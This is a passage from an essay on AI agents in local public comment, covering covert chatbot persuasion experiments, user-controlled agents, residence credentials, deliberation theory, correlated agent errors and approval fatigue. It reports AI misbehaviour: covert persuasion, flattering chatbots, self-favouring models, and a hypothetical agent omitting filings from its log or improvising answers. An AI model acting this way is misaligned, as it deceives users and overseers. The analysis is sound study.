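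All of these people had agreed to talk with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of hidden persuasion by a chatbot people use every day. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for a month. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used the ordinary chatbot. A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation on the topic.

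The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. The eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open one.

One reason is that the chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. In the covert group, 40 percent of people never saw it mentioned, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. But people whose earlier chats had offered more openings were no more persuaded than the rest, so passing remarks also seem to have little persuasive effect.

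This is reassuring about general chatbots but less so about civic agents, because politics may never come up with a chatbot, while a civic agent is meant to raise issues like the bus lane, explain them and ask what the user thinks. In a side experiment closer to that situation, from the same study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which gave some of them a rosy picture and others a balanced one. The rosy version shifted attitudes about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A civic agent that slants its explanations might have a similar effect, though nobody has measured this on a local issue.

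People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. An individual user could hardly rely on such a slight suspicion. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could do better by repeatedly asking chatbots the same questions and watching for changes in the answers. A public library or local newspaper could do this on a small scale by asking the popular agents every month to explain the same past council decision and publishing their answers side by side.

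### Agents that users control

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that the underlying problem is who controls the agent. They distinguish platform agents, which large technology companies run in their own interest, from agent advocates, which act only for their users. They expect platform agents to win by default because the companies already have the users and the data, and need to earn back the billions they have spent.

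Much of their argument is about shopping and social media, but two of the harms they describe would also apply to civic agents. Today's targeted advertising relies mostly on statistical patterns, whereas an agent that has interviewed its user about her politics would know her more like a friend does, and could manipulate her more precisely. Switching agents could also be hard. After five years, the renter's agent would know her views on parking, schools and taxes, and a new one would have to learn them from scratch, so she might stay with an agent she no longer trusted.

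Kapoor and colleagues propose running agent advocates on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, preferably with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They also want publicly funded models and computing power, rules that let users take their data to a competitor, and regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that platform agents will probably be more convenient, and that a small company that starts out on its users' side may later want to become a platform. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal to its user. They reply that moving even part of the way towards user control would be an improvement.

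If a resident runs the model herself, no company can change its instructions or read her conversations, but the model keeps whatever leanings it acquired in training. Finke and Casper found that DeepSeek's models, which the company publishes for anyone to run, favour DeepSeek. A user-controlled agent would therefore need outside testing as much as any other.

### Five questions for officials

A clerk who receives a comment from an agent may want to know whether a real person is behind it, whether that person lives in the city, and whether the city has already counted her. The clerk may also want to know whether she authorised the agent and approved this particular text. A comment can pass some of these tests and fail others. The San Pablo resident whose letter someone forged was real but had authorised nobody. A person who tells a service to object to all new housing has authorised it, but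 has never seen the letters it files.

Most of the checks on offer answer only one or two of the questions.

| Check | Real person? | Resident? | Counted once? | Authorised the agent? | Approved the text? | Whom it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode question | No | Weak evidence | No | No | No | People with no fixed address |
| Confirmation email | Weak evidence | No | No | Weak evidence | Yes, if she reads the text and replies herself | People who lack email or miss the message |
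| City login | Depends on the sign-up check | If the city has checked the address | Once per account | Only if agents have their own access | No | Tenants, if accounts come from utility bills |
| Residence credential | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | People without proof of address or a suitable device |
| AI detector | No | No | No | No | No | People who translate, or who write like a machine |

Postcode questions are popular because they require people to disclose little. Kelly Hickler, a planner who co-wrote a guide to online commenting, recommends them in Planning Magazine because more intrusive checks make people worry about data leaks. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley, would also ask about commenters' stake in the issue, such as whether someone commenting on a bike lane cycles regularly. These questions help officials interpret honest comments, but a dishonest campaign can enter any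 postcode.

A confirmation email would have caught many forgeries in the past, since the forger usually couldn't open the victim's inbox. It works less well when people give their agents access to their email, because the agent can click the confirmation link itself. Officials should also be careful about treating a missing reply as a sign of forgery. Few of the senders the South Coast air district contacted replied, and a rule that discarded every unconfirmed comment could throw out far more real comments than fake ones.

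The district is now considering human verification for all submissions. If this means a puzzle on the web form, it would check whether a person is at the keyboard, but not whether the comment was submitted on a real person's behalf. A good agent might solve the puzzle anyway, and the puzzle might block blind residents. AI detectors, which SB 1159 lets agencies use for some media, have the same flaw because they examine the comment rather than its sender.

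A residence credential can answer the first three questions without revealing a name. The city checks someone's address once and puts a signed digital credential on her phone, along with a secret number *k*. For each hearing *h*, the phone computes a tag

*t* = *F*(*k*, *h*)

where *F* always gives the same result for the same inputs, but nobody can work backwards from *t* to *k*. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics showing that *k* belongs to a valid credential without showing whose. If she comments twice on the bus lane, both comments carry the same tag, and the city counts her once. At the next hearing *h* is different, so her tag is too, and the city can't link her comments across hearings. All of this depends on the city issuing only one credential to each resident.

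The credential should be optional. Many people with a stake, such as a nurse who rides the bus in from the next town, live elsewhere. In California, the Brown Act also bars councils from requiring people to give their names to attend. A city could read every comment for its facts and arguments, and use only the verified ones to count how many people hold each view. Someone without a credential could still report a flooded street.

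### One comment from start to finish

Suppose the renter's city adopts this design. In January she takes her lease to the library, where a staff member checks it and sets up the credential. People without smartphones get a card that works on the library's computers.

She then writes a mandate. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes an agent as having no rights of its own on a platform and acting only within the account holder's permission. A civic mandate could work the same way. Her mandate lets the agent watch every public body in the city, draft comments on transport and housing within a mile of her home, and file the ones she has approved. It doesn't allow the agent to speak or negotiate for her, and it expires on 31 December.

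In May the agent flags the bus lane and asks what she thinks. She tells it about her mother's visits and the steep hill. The agent drafts 150 words, she deletes a sentence about "accessibility outcomes", and she approves the rest with her fingerprint. Her phone then signs the exact text with a key that the agent can't use. If anyone changes a word afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

The city receives the text, the signature, the proof of residence, the tag and the relevant part of the mandate. It also receives a disclosure label: "An AI drafted this from the resident's own statement. She edited and approved it." The city's software checks these and sends back a receipt. The clerk can answer all five questions without knowing the resident's name.

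The agent also keeps a log of the documents it read, what she told it, each draft and each filing. In June she finds in the log a draft objecting to a hotel two streets away, which the agent never filed because she hadn't approved it. A dishonest agent could leave things out of the log, so the city should let her look up the receipts for everything filed with her credential and compare them with the log.

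Even this design has gaps. Her fingerprint shows that she approved the text, but she may not have read it, and a campaign could pay residents five dollars each to approve its letters. If her mandate let the agent file comments on its own, those comments would need a label showing that she hadn't seen the text. Officials would probably give them less weight, so people would be tempted to mislabel them. The city could discourage this by asking a random sample of commenters, through the same app, whether the label was right, and by suspending the credentials of people who lied.

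### What the records could reveal

A comment to a council is generally a public record, and the details submitted with it may be too. Florida, for instance, treats email addresses sent to government offices as public records. This was less of a worry when finding a neighbour's comments meant reading years of meeting minutes. A landlord or employer could now ask an AI agent to collect every comment a person has made to every local body, which would take it a few minutes. Afzalan suggests letting people stay anonymous once the city has validated them, which a residence credential makes possible. But the details in a comment can still identify someone. The renter's neighbours, for example, could probably work out whose mother can't manage the hill.

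An agent's private profile of a resident is more sensitive than anything she files. It may include opinions she has never told anyone and what she would settle for. If a developer learned from a leak that she would accept half the parking spaces, his agent would have no reason to offer more.

Courts can also demand such records. In 2025, during The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal judge ordered the company to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had erased. If the renter sued over the bus lane, the city's lawyers could ask for her relevant conversations with her agent, which probably wouldn't be protected the way conversations with a lawyer are.

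Keeping the profile on her own device would protect it from a breach at the company and from a court order that only the company receives, but not from a demand addressed to her. The safest agent would store little, but she needs the log to check what it has done in her name. A reasonable compromise is to keep the receipts and final texts and delete the interviews and drafts after a few months, unless she expects a lawsuit, in which case she may have a legal duty to keep them.

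## What is lost when citizens do not take part themselves?

Even if the renter's agent reported her views accurately, served nobody else and filed only what she approved, some political theorists would object, because they think taking part in politics has value beyond the comments it produces. Most of them had in mind an attentive citizen who reads the staff report and listens to her neighbours. But hardly any residents speak at council meetings, so for most residents the alternative to using an agent is saying nothing. Anyone who objects to agents therefore has to show either that saying nothing is better than commenting through an agent, or that agents would draw away people who now turn up.

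### Views that people form by discussing

Schneier and Sanders are broadly hopeful about AI proxies, but they raise a basic worry in AI Frontiers. Political preferences don't sit in people's heads waiting for an AI to find them, because people form them through education, discussion and debate. As an argument against agents, this runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can represent only a view that its user already has.
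2. On most local questions, people form their views by discussing them with others.
3. A user who sends an agent skips that discussion.
4. On most local questions, therefore, the agent has no view to represent and has to invent one.

The second premise is only partly true of the renter. She knew about her mother's visits and the steep hill before anyone discussed the bus lane. But she may not know that a nursing home's night staff depend on the bus, and hearing this from one of them might change her mind.

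Good discussions do educate the people who take part. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, review studies of organised forums in which participants learned facts, noticed concerns they had missed and changed their views. But those forums had trained facilitators and carefully chosen participants. A resident who waits until eleven at night to address a council for three minutes gets very little of this benefit, so she loses less by sending an agent than the argument for taking part in person assumes.

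The third premise is also doubtful, because a user can reconsider while talking to her agent. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, participants changed their preferred budgets almost as much with an agent as in direct discussion, though the direct discussion was with AI speakers rather than neighbours.

An agent may also be too agreeable to replace discussion with a neighbour. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots that validated people's beliefs made those people more extreme and more certain. Participants considered the flattering chatbot unbiased and the disagreeable one biased, although both were equally biased in opposite directions. Schneier and Sanders fear that people who start to believe an AI's version of their preferences could lose any convictions of their own.

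A better interview might reduce this problem. Enríquez tested a chatbot that asked people to spell out the arguments for their own position, without adding any information. Their positions became less extreme, apparently because they thought more about other people's perspectives, but their arguments did not improve. An agent could easily interview its user this way before drafting anything.

An interview can't cover an option that nobody has thought of yet. If someone at the hearing proposes a bus lane that operates only at rush hour, the renter's agent has no instructions about it. It can guess or go back and ask her. The first premise of the argument is true in this case, and it is an objection to any agent that doesn't ask.

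### What taking part teaches

John Stuart Mill thought that public duties educate people. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), he gave the examples of jury service and parish office, where a citizen has to "weigh interests not his own". Carole Pateman extended the idea to the workplace in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She argued that people who help run things gain the skill and confidence to do more of it. If Mill and Pateman are right, and AI agents take over the duties that teach people these skills, a city could gradually run short of people who know how to govern it.

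Nobody seems to have tested whether agents weaken civic skills. The nearest evidence comes from schoolwork and puzzles, where relying on AI often leaves people worse at working alone. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 without restriction did 48 percent better in maths practice, but 17 percent worse than the control group in an exam taken without it. Students given a version that offered hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

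People may also give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) tested people on fraction problems after taking away the AI that had been helping them. They solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had worked without AI. In the first experiment, some may have qualified for the test only because the AI had answered the earlier questions. The second experiment addressed this flaw.

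*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, provides weaker evidence. People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been worse at the puzzles to begin with.

None of these tasks closely resembles local politics. Drafting a comment is the part of participation most like schoolwork, and a resident who always lets her agent do it will probably get worse at it or never learn how. Whether she also gets worse at bargaining with a neighbour is unknown. None of these studies measured concern for other people, which is the more important half of Mill's argument.

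The best reply is that most residents don't take part now, so they aren't learning from it. A resident who has never read a staff report can't lose the skill of reading one, and an agent that explains what a variance is may be the first to teach her about local government. The agent could also ask what she would say before it offers a draft, much like the hints in Bastani's trial.

Public comment may not teach citizens much anyway. A juror has to reach a verdict with people who disagree, whereas a commenter only has to make a demand. Mill's argument therefore supports the three-minute speech much less than it supports bodies like the civic assembly in Deschutes County, where 30 residents had to agree on recommendations. The woman in London, Ontario, who used her five minutes to argue that the hearing had come too late probably learned something from the unanimous vote that followed, but not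 what Mill thought participation would teach.

The loss could still be serious for a small number of people. Cities depend on residents who come to one meeting about, say, a dangerous crossing, get interested, and are chairing the planning commission five years later. If an agent had handled the crossing efficiently, some of them would have stayed home, and nobody would have noticed the loss for years.

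Residents also meet one another by taking part. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy has concentrated too much on deliberation and should look at lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. If forty tenants' agents each filed an excellent comment, the tenants might never learn each other's names, and they would have no association like Arden's when the next project came along. An agent could help by asking its user whether she wants to meet the six other people on her street who share her concern, but she would have to meet them herself.

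### Could a crowd of agents judge well?

One argument for democracy is that many people together judge better than one person alone. The mathematical version of this argument is the Condorcet jury theorem, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (2024), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Lorenzo Manuali of the University of Michigan doubt that the theorem extends to AI agents that stand in for voters.

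Imagine an odd number of voters choosing between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with the same probability *p*, which is more than one half, and one voter's mistakes are independent of another's. Condorcet's result is that the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty. With three voters who are each right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are, which gives

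*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is right more often than its individual members because voters who are right usually outvote those who make a mistake. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) works out the case of 14 equally accurate advisers, with ties broken by a coin toss. The majority is right 93.8 percent of the time overall but only 84.5 percent of the time when the advisers split 8 to 6, so someone who relies on the vote ought to know the margin.

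The theorem no longer applies when agents share errors, because too few of them are right to outvote the rest. Suppose the renter's neighbours all have agents that run on one model, and the council asks whether various road changes would shorten bus journeys. On three-quarters of these questions, the model interprets the traffic study correctly, and each agent is right 90 percent of the time. On the rest, it misinterprets the study, and each agent is right only 10 percent of the time. Overall, each agent is still right 70 percent of the time.

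| Number of agents | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 74% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% |
| 1,001 | Almost 100% | 75% |

The crowd of agents can't answer more than 75 percent of the questions correctly, because nearly all the agents make the same mistake on the other quarter. On those questions, adding agents makes it more certain that the majority will be wrong.

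*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a general formula for this effect. If *N* agents are each right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the average correlation between any two agents' being right, then the share of agents that are right has a variance of

*p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) / *N*

The variance shrinks towards zero as *N* grows if the agents are uncorrelated, but correlation keeps it from falling below *p*(1 − *p*)*ρ*. *N* correlated agents give the same variance as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. In the example *ρ* is about 0.57, so 1,001 agents are equivalent by this measure to fewer than two independent ones.

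Real models share errors, though less than the agents in the example do. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes that language models often go wrong on the same cases, and uses votes from 28 models on four tasks to calculate how large a majority to require. Requiring a larger majority helps when errors overlap a little, but it wouldn't help in the example, where about 90 percent of the agents agree on the wrong answer.

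Letting the agents talk to each other first could make matters worse. Anthis and colleagues cite one study in which agents assigned different political positions drifted towards their model's own leanings as they debated. In another, groups of interacting agents developed biases that no single agent had shown.

Human crowds break the theorem's conditions too. Neighbours who all read the same Facebook group will share its mistakes, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) studies how opinion leaders can make voters' judgements depend on one another. The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether the lane would shorten journeys. Whether shorter journeys matter more than parking probably has no correct answer. On that question, the agents need to report what their users want rather than be wise as a group, and their shared errors matter because they can lead the agents to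 misstate public opinion.

Lazar and Manuali's doubt therefore applies mainly to questions of fact that many agents answer from the same documents. If forty agents running on one model approve of a noise study, an official learns roughly as much as from one agent's approval. The official gets something closer to forty separate observations when the agents pass on what their users hear at night.

Lazar and Manuali oppose using language models in formal democratic decisions, but they welcome them in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, organise and hold leaders to account. Public comment doesn't fit neatly into either category, since it is part of a formal procedure but decides nothing. Some of their doubts are about how well models performed in 2024, which matters less now. Better models would make fewer mistakes, but agents that share a model would still tend to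 make the same ones.

### Reasons and blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to what she calls blind deference. She developed the idea in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, where she argues against leaving political decisions to experts or randomly chosen citizens. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) answers her critics by separating three kinds of blindness. Lafont doesn't discuss AI agents, so the examples in the last column apply her definitions to them.

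| Kind of blindness | What the person lacks | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Any reason to expect the decision she would make herself if she thought it through with the relevant information | Letting an agent vote by its own idea of the public good |
| Reflective | Any reason at all for choosing this agent | Using whichever agent came with the phone |
| Informational | Any knowledge of the issue | Leaving a sewer contract to an agent that knows her priorities |

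Lafont argues that people govern themselves only if they have some control over the content of the rules they live under, and that someone who defers in a politically blind way gives up that control. Lafont does not object to people delegating decisions, or to their knowing nothing about a technical subject such as sewers, as long as there is some reason to expect the delegate to decide as they would.

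By this definition, a user isn't deferring blindly if her agent has proved accurate on similar questions, even if it is sometimes wrong. Deferring to an agent that knows only her age and education is much harder to defend, because predictions based on those facts are hardly more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Deferring to a trustee may be completely blind. A user might choose one because she thinks it has better judgment than she does, but Lafont points out that this gives her no reason to expect it to decide as she would have.

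Being able to turn an agent off doesn't solve the problem. As Lafont reads her, Jane Mansbridge, another theorist of democracy, seems to assume that deference isn't blind if people have authorised someone and can withdraw that authority. Lafont replies that people who hand every decision to a dictator don't live in a democracy just because they could change their minds later. A company would therefore need a better defence of its autonomous agent than that users can cancel at any time.

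Lafont also thinks that citizens owe one another reasons. A scientist can ignore a view that she considers long disproved, but political decisions force people to do things, and everyone subject to them has an equal claim to shape them. The majority therefore has to answer the minority's actual concerns, however mistaken they seem. In Lafont's example, a mother who is certain that her son shouldn't text while driving still owes him an explanation that takes his objections seriously, so that he can come to accept the rule as his own. People who give reasons also have to accept that they may lose the argument. In a second version of the example, the mother and son argue about his vegan diet, and he eventually persuades her.

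The renter and the bus passengers who want her parking space owe each other reasons in this sense. If agents conduct the whole exchange, the two sides may never hear each other's reasons.

Hearings don't meet this standard either. Speakers address the council and seldom answer one another, and Enríquez and colleagues say that people in open comment periods broadcast their views without engaging with alternatives. Most people who comment on California's state regulations probably never read the agency's written answer. An agent could improve on this by finding the paragraph that responds to its user's point and showing it to her.

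The difficulty comes when the agent meets a good argument against its user's position. If it concedes, it gives up her position without her consent. If she has told it never to concede, the other side's reasons can't have any effect, and people who give their agents this instruction are effectively refusing to deliberate. The agent could also take the argument back to her and ask what she thinks of it. That would satisfy Lafont's demand fairly well, because she would then be taking part.

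### Who stands behind the words

When Franklin Trujillo played Palm Beach County's commissioners a recording of the noise he could hear at his house, he was also vouching for that evidence. The commissioners could ask him when he had made the recording, and a neighbour could contradict him. If he had faked it, he would have had to live with the embarrassment. The philosopher Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that telling someone something differs from showing them a photograph because the speaker takes responsibility for its being true.

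An AI agent has no reputation among neighbors and doesn't have to live beside the people it misleads. If testimony deserves weight because someone can be held accountable for it, then a statement an agent makes on its own account deserves much less weight, even if it turns out to be accurate.

California's legislature gave a similar reason for SB 1159. According to the bill's findings, as set out in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the state's open-government laws presuppose participants with "consciousness, moral agency, deliberative judgment, and membership in the political community". Consciousness is an odd requirement, because the same laws let companies take part, and companies aren't conscious. A company can take part because people with authority speak for it and a court can hold it liable for what they do. A lack of accountability would have been a better reason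 to exclude AI than a lack of consciousness, and it wouldn't have committed the legislature to a view about machine minds.

People already speak for others. Low and Duys give the example of a tenant who sits on a building's committee and speaks for the other flats. Elected council members represent thousands of people who have never met them. Arden's association sent a lawyer to make the residents' case, and no one thinks the residents went unheard because of it.

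The lawyer, however, answers to the clients for what he says and can lose his licence for lying to a tribunal. An agent relies on its user for this accountability. When the renter reads and approves a draft, she vouches for the letter as fully as if she had typed it. But if a commissioner asks the agent how often ice closes the hill and it makes a plausible guess, nobody has vouched for the answer. To avoid this, the agent would have to say that it doesn't know and will ask the renter.

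People can also value speaking for themselves. A woman who tells the council about the crossing where her husband died may want its members to look at her while she says it. An agent could state the facts more clearly, but that would not give her this. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study showed a mild version of this preference, and it had little to do with how accurate they thought their agents were.

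The effects of AI on the experience of citizenship have received relatively little attention, according to the abstract of a talk by Lowry Pressly, a political theorist at Stanford, in UC Santa Cruz's *Philosophy Colloquium* (2025). The talk is about what people might lose, and perhaps gain, when machines become partners in democratic deliberation.

Even if the widow writes every word of her letter by hand, she hasn't been heard if the city's software sorts it into "pedestrian safety" and no official reads it. Councils that worry about residents using agents to speak for them should worry at least as much about using software instead of reading the letters themselves. Most people would probably accept both for a routine objection to a parking change.

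### Help without replacement

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland argue that AI should help citizens deliberate but never judge or conclude for them, which would avoid most of these losses. AI can translate, summarise thousands of contributions, prompt people to reflect and keep a discussion civil, at little extra cost per participant. They would use AI to make information easier to get but leave citizens the effort of thinking it through, because they believe the benefits of deliberation come from that effort. Their safeguards include making AI help optional, offering several suggestions instead of one, and having a person check whatever the AI writes.

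Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that finds agreement among positions people have already stated from AI that writes the agreement itself, which they think risks replacing deliberation. This distinction is less clear than it sounds, because they cite the Habermas Machine as an example of the first kind even though it drafts the group's statement. People then criticise the draft, which is probably why it seems acceptable. An agent that drafts a letter for its user to correct would seem acceptable for the same reason.

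The question is harder to answer for people who will never attend anything. Enríquez and colleagues recognize that hearings exclude shift workers, working parents and people who don't speak the language well. Online discussion with translation would help many of them, but it wouldn't reach everyone. In Aarau, where residents only had to vote on a budget, about 88 percent of those eligible did not.

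Some people prefer in-person meetings to any online discussion. Enríquez and colleagues respond by asking whether online formats extend the benefits of deliberation to people who would otherwise miss out entirely. Supporters of agents can make a similar argument about people who take part in neither. These people won't gain the benefits of deliberating with or without an agent, but an agent might at least get their interests counted.

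Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments by Mooers and colleagues (2024) in which people could hand their votes to others. Groups did worse with delegation than when everyone voted, and also worse than when people who were unsure could abstain. This is a warning about delegating on questions of fact, because it leaves fewer independent judgements. But the participants in those experiments all wanted the right answer, so someone who abstained gave up nothing. The renter's neighbours want different things, so those who say nothing may lose out.

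In an invented example, 100 households live along the bus route. Twenty speak at the hearing, 14 for keeping the parking and 6 for the lane. Of the 80 that stay home, 60 want the lane and 20 want the parking. Now suppose each absent household has an agent. In one case, the agents misreport 27 percent of the households on each side. In the other, they misreport 40 percent of the lane's supporters and nobody else.

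| What the council hears | For the lane | For parking |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's true view | 66 | 34 |
| The hearing alone | 6 | 14 |
| Hearing plus agents with even errors | 55 | 45 |
| Hearing plus agents with one-sided errors | 42 | 58 |

At the hearing, 30 percent of speakers support the lane, while actual support on the street is 66 percent. Agents that err equally in both directions still show majority support. Biased agents show 42 percent support, which is closer to the truth than the hearing's figure, but they may do more harm than the hearing alone because a count of 100 households looks complete, while twenty speakers are clearly only part of the street.

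Without an AI agent, absent households could still be heard through a poll. A poll would satisfy Enríquez and colleagues' rule, because people would give their own answers rather than have them predicted. But a pollster wouldn't tell anyone about the next decision.

The line therefore seems right that citizens should form their own views, but too strict about who may deliver them. A man who works nights might spend ten minutes telling an agent that he depends on the first bus, and never think about the city again. If the agent passes on only that, labelled as his standing concern, it doesn't replace any deliberation he would have done. If it also decides that he opposes the rezoning on Alderman Street, it is making up a view for him. Someone who never signed up hasn't authorised an agent to do either, and may have stayed away on purpose.

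Many people would need less than an AI proxy to take part. Someone who never attends public meetings may not have heard about them in time. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI could make lawmaking more democratic just by telling people when an issue that matters to them comes up, even if they would never accept an AI in their place.

Some of those affected by a decision can't take part, however much notice is given. Schneier and Sanders suggest AI proxies for children, animals and future generations. These proxies wouldn't cause anyone to lose civic skills or miss a discussion, so several of the objections to agents don't apply. But a five-year-old can't check what an agent says about her playground, and a person born in 2090 can't withdraw an agent's authority to speak for them. A living person would have to be accountable for these agents, as a guardian is accountable to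 a court.

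## Which parts of participation can be handed over?

The safest tasks to give an agent are those where a mistake would be minor, the user could undo it, and it would harm nobody else. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide to building agents, uses similar criteria to decide when an agent should stop for approval. For example, an agent can generally read files without asking, but it should always get approval before sending an email, because sending can't be undone.

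The table applies these criteria to the tasks a resident might hand over. The savings are rough guesses for one contested decision.

| Task | What the user saves | What can go wrong | Can she undo it? | Who else bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Several hours | The agent misreports what happened | Yes, if she checks the recording before the vote | Almost nobody |
| Flag | An hour of reading agendas | The agent leaves out something she cares about | No, once the deadline has passed | Neighbours she would have told |
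| Explain | An hour with the staff report | The explanation is wrong or slanted | Yes, but less easily once she has made up her mind | People affected by the view she forms |
| Draft | An hour of writing | The draft gives the wrong reasons or drops a local detail | Yes, until she sends it | Nobody, until she sends it |
| Submit | Two minutes | Officials receive a view or a fact that isn't hers | Partly, by sending a correction before the vote | Officials, and residents on the other side |
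| Speak | An evening | The agent improvises an answer | Hardly, because officials have heard it | People waiting to speak |
| Negotiate | Weeks of meetings | The agent reveals or gives up too much | Rarely, once others rely on the deal | Neighbours who were not part of the deal |

Citizens can save a lot of time at little risk by having an AI agent watch meetings for them. On 17 November 2026, the school board in Tucson, Arizona, held a hearing on closing seven schools, and the meeting lasted nearly four and a half hours. Tucson Daily Brief's report on it, *Families pack TUSD hearing to fight school closures* (2026), appeared the same night and takes about five minutes to read. Claude Opus 5.5 drafted the report from a machine transcript, and a journalist edited it.

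Submission is much less worth handing over. An agent that files without the user saves her only the perhaps two minutes it takes to read and send a finished draft, and filing is the step where a mistake reaches officials and starts to affect other people. A resident can therefore get most of the benefit of an agent without letting it file on its own.

Negotiation can be divided between an agent and its user. The agent could find out whether a developer would lower a wall or move a delivery entrance, and the user could then accept or refuse any offer. This still carries some risk, because if the agent hints that the user would settle for less, it can't take the hint back. A deal can also hurt people who had no part in it. If the agents of forty residents get the delivery entrance moved away from their street, the lorries will go past someone else's home, perhaps that of a tenant who has no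 agent.

### When should the agent ask?

An agent saves its user little time if it asks her about everything, but it will sometimes misrepresent her if it never asks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Value of Information* that an agent ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve its decision enough to outweigh the burden on the user.

This becomes a simple rule when the agent has to choose between supporting and opposing a proposal. Let *p* be the chance that it has the user's view right, *L* the cost of getting it wrong, and *c* the cost of asking. If the agent acts without asking, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *L*. If it asks, she tells it the answer and loses only *c*. The agent should therefore act alone only if

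(1 − *p*) × *L* < *c*

Suppose a wrong comment about the bus lane would be as bad for the renter as losing 60 minutes, and answering a question takes her 5 minutes. If the agent is 90 percent sure of her view, the expected loss from acting is 6 minutes, so it should ask. If it is 95 percent sure, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so it should act. The threshold is 1 − *c*/*L*, or about 92 percent, where *c* is the time she spends answering and *L* is the loss from a wrong comment.

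The agent needs to be surer when more is at stake. If she would lose 600 minutes to a mistake, the agent should ask her unless it is more than 99 percent sure. At the 73 percent accuracy that Park and colleagues found with interviews and surveys, an agent should ask whenever she would lose more than about 18 minutes to a mistake, which is probably the case for most things worth commenting on.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the scores measured only how well the agent served its user, and a public comment also affects other people. Suppose the agent reports a flood that its user never saw, and city staff spend ten hours looking into it. If the rule counted the staff's 600 minutes as well as the user's 60, the agent would have to be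 over 99 percent sure before acting alone. An agent can also burden others when it is right. Four hundred accurate letters from one user would still take staff days to read, and asking her about each one wouldn't reduce that time.

The other weakness is that the agent has to estimate *p*. Suppose it estimates that it is right 95 percent of the time, but it is right only 75 percent of the time. Acting then loses 15 minutes on average, three times as long as asking takes, but the agent won't ask because it expects to lose only 3 minutes.

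This mistake is most likely on new questions. At the Tucson hearing, board member Val Romero said the district needed to close 17 schools, but he opposed merging Collier Elementary into Bloom and argued in favour of another school on the list. An agent that knew only his general view would have confidently but wrongly predicted that he supported the merger. People may also not know what to tell an agent in advance. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), participants often didn't mention a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent go against it.

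Questions also become more of a burden as they add up. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) therefore limits an agent to *N* questions and has it maximise *R* − *λA*, where *R* is how well the task goes, *A* is the demand on the user's attention, and *λ* is how much she minds that demand. Suppose the renter allows two questions a month, and guessing on three decisions would lose her an expected 60, 20 and 6 minutes. The agent should ask about the first two and file nothing on the third. Unlike a shopping agent, which fails if it buys nothing, a civic agent can stay silent, and it should do so by default when it can't ask or gets no reply.

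Asking a question early is less of a burden than asking it late. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) finds that when asking imposes little burden, the best policy is to ask at once and keep searching while waiting for the answer. A civic agent could send its question on the day the agenda appears and read the staff report in the meantime.

### Why approval can become a formality

Requiring a user to approve every comment can solve these problems only if she reads what she approves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people get so many requests from an agent that they stop paying close attention to them.

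The best figures on how people review an agent's requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 percent of requests to carry out individual actions. Most of those actions were probably harmless, so the high rate alone is not alarming. Anthropic therefore slipped one clearly dangerous command into the work of each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

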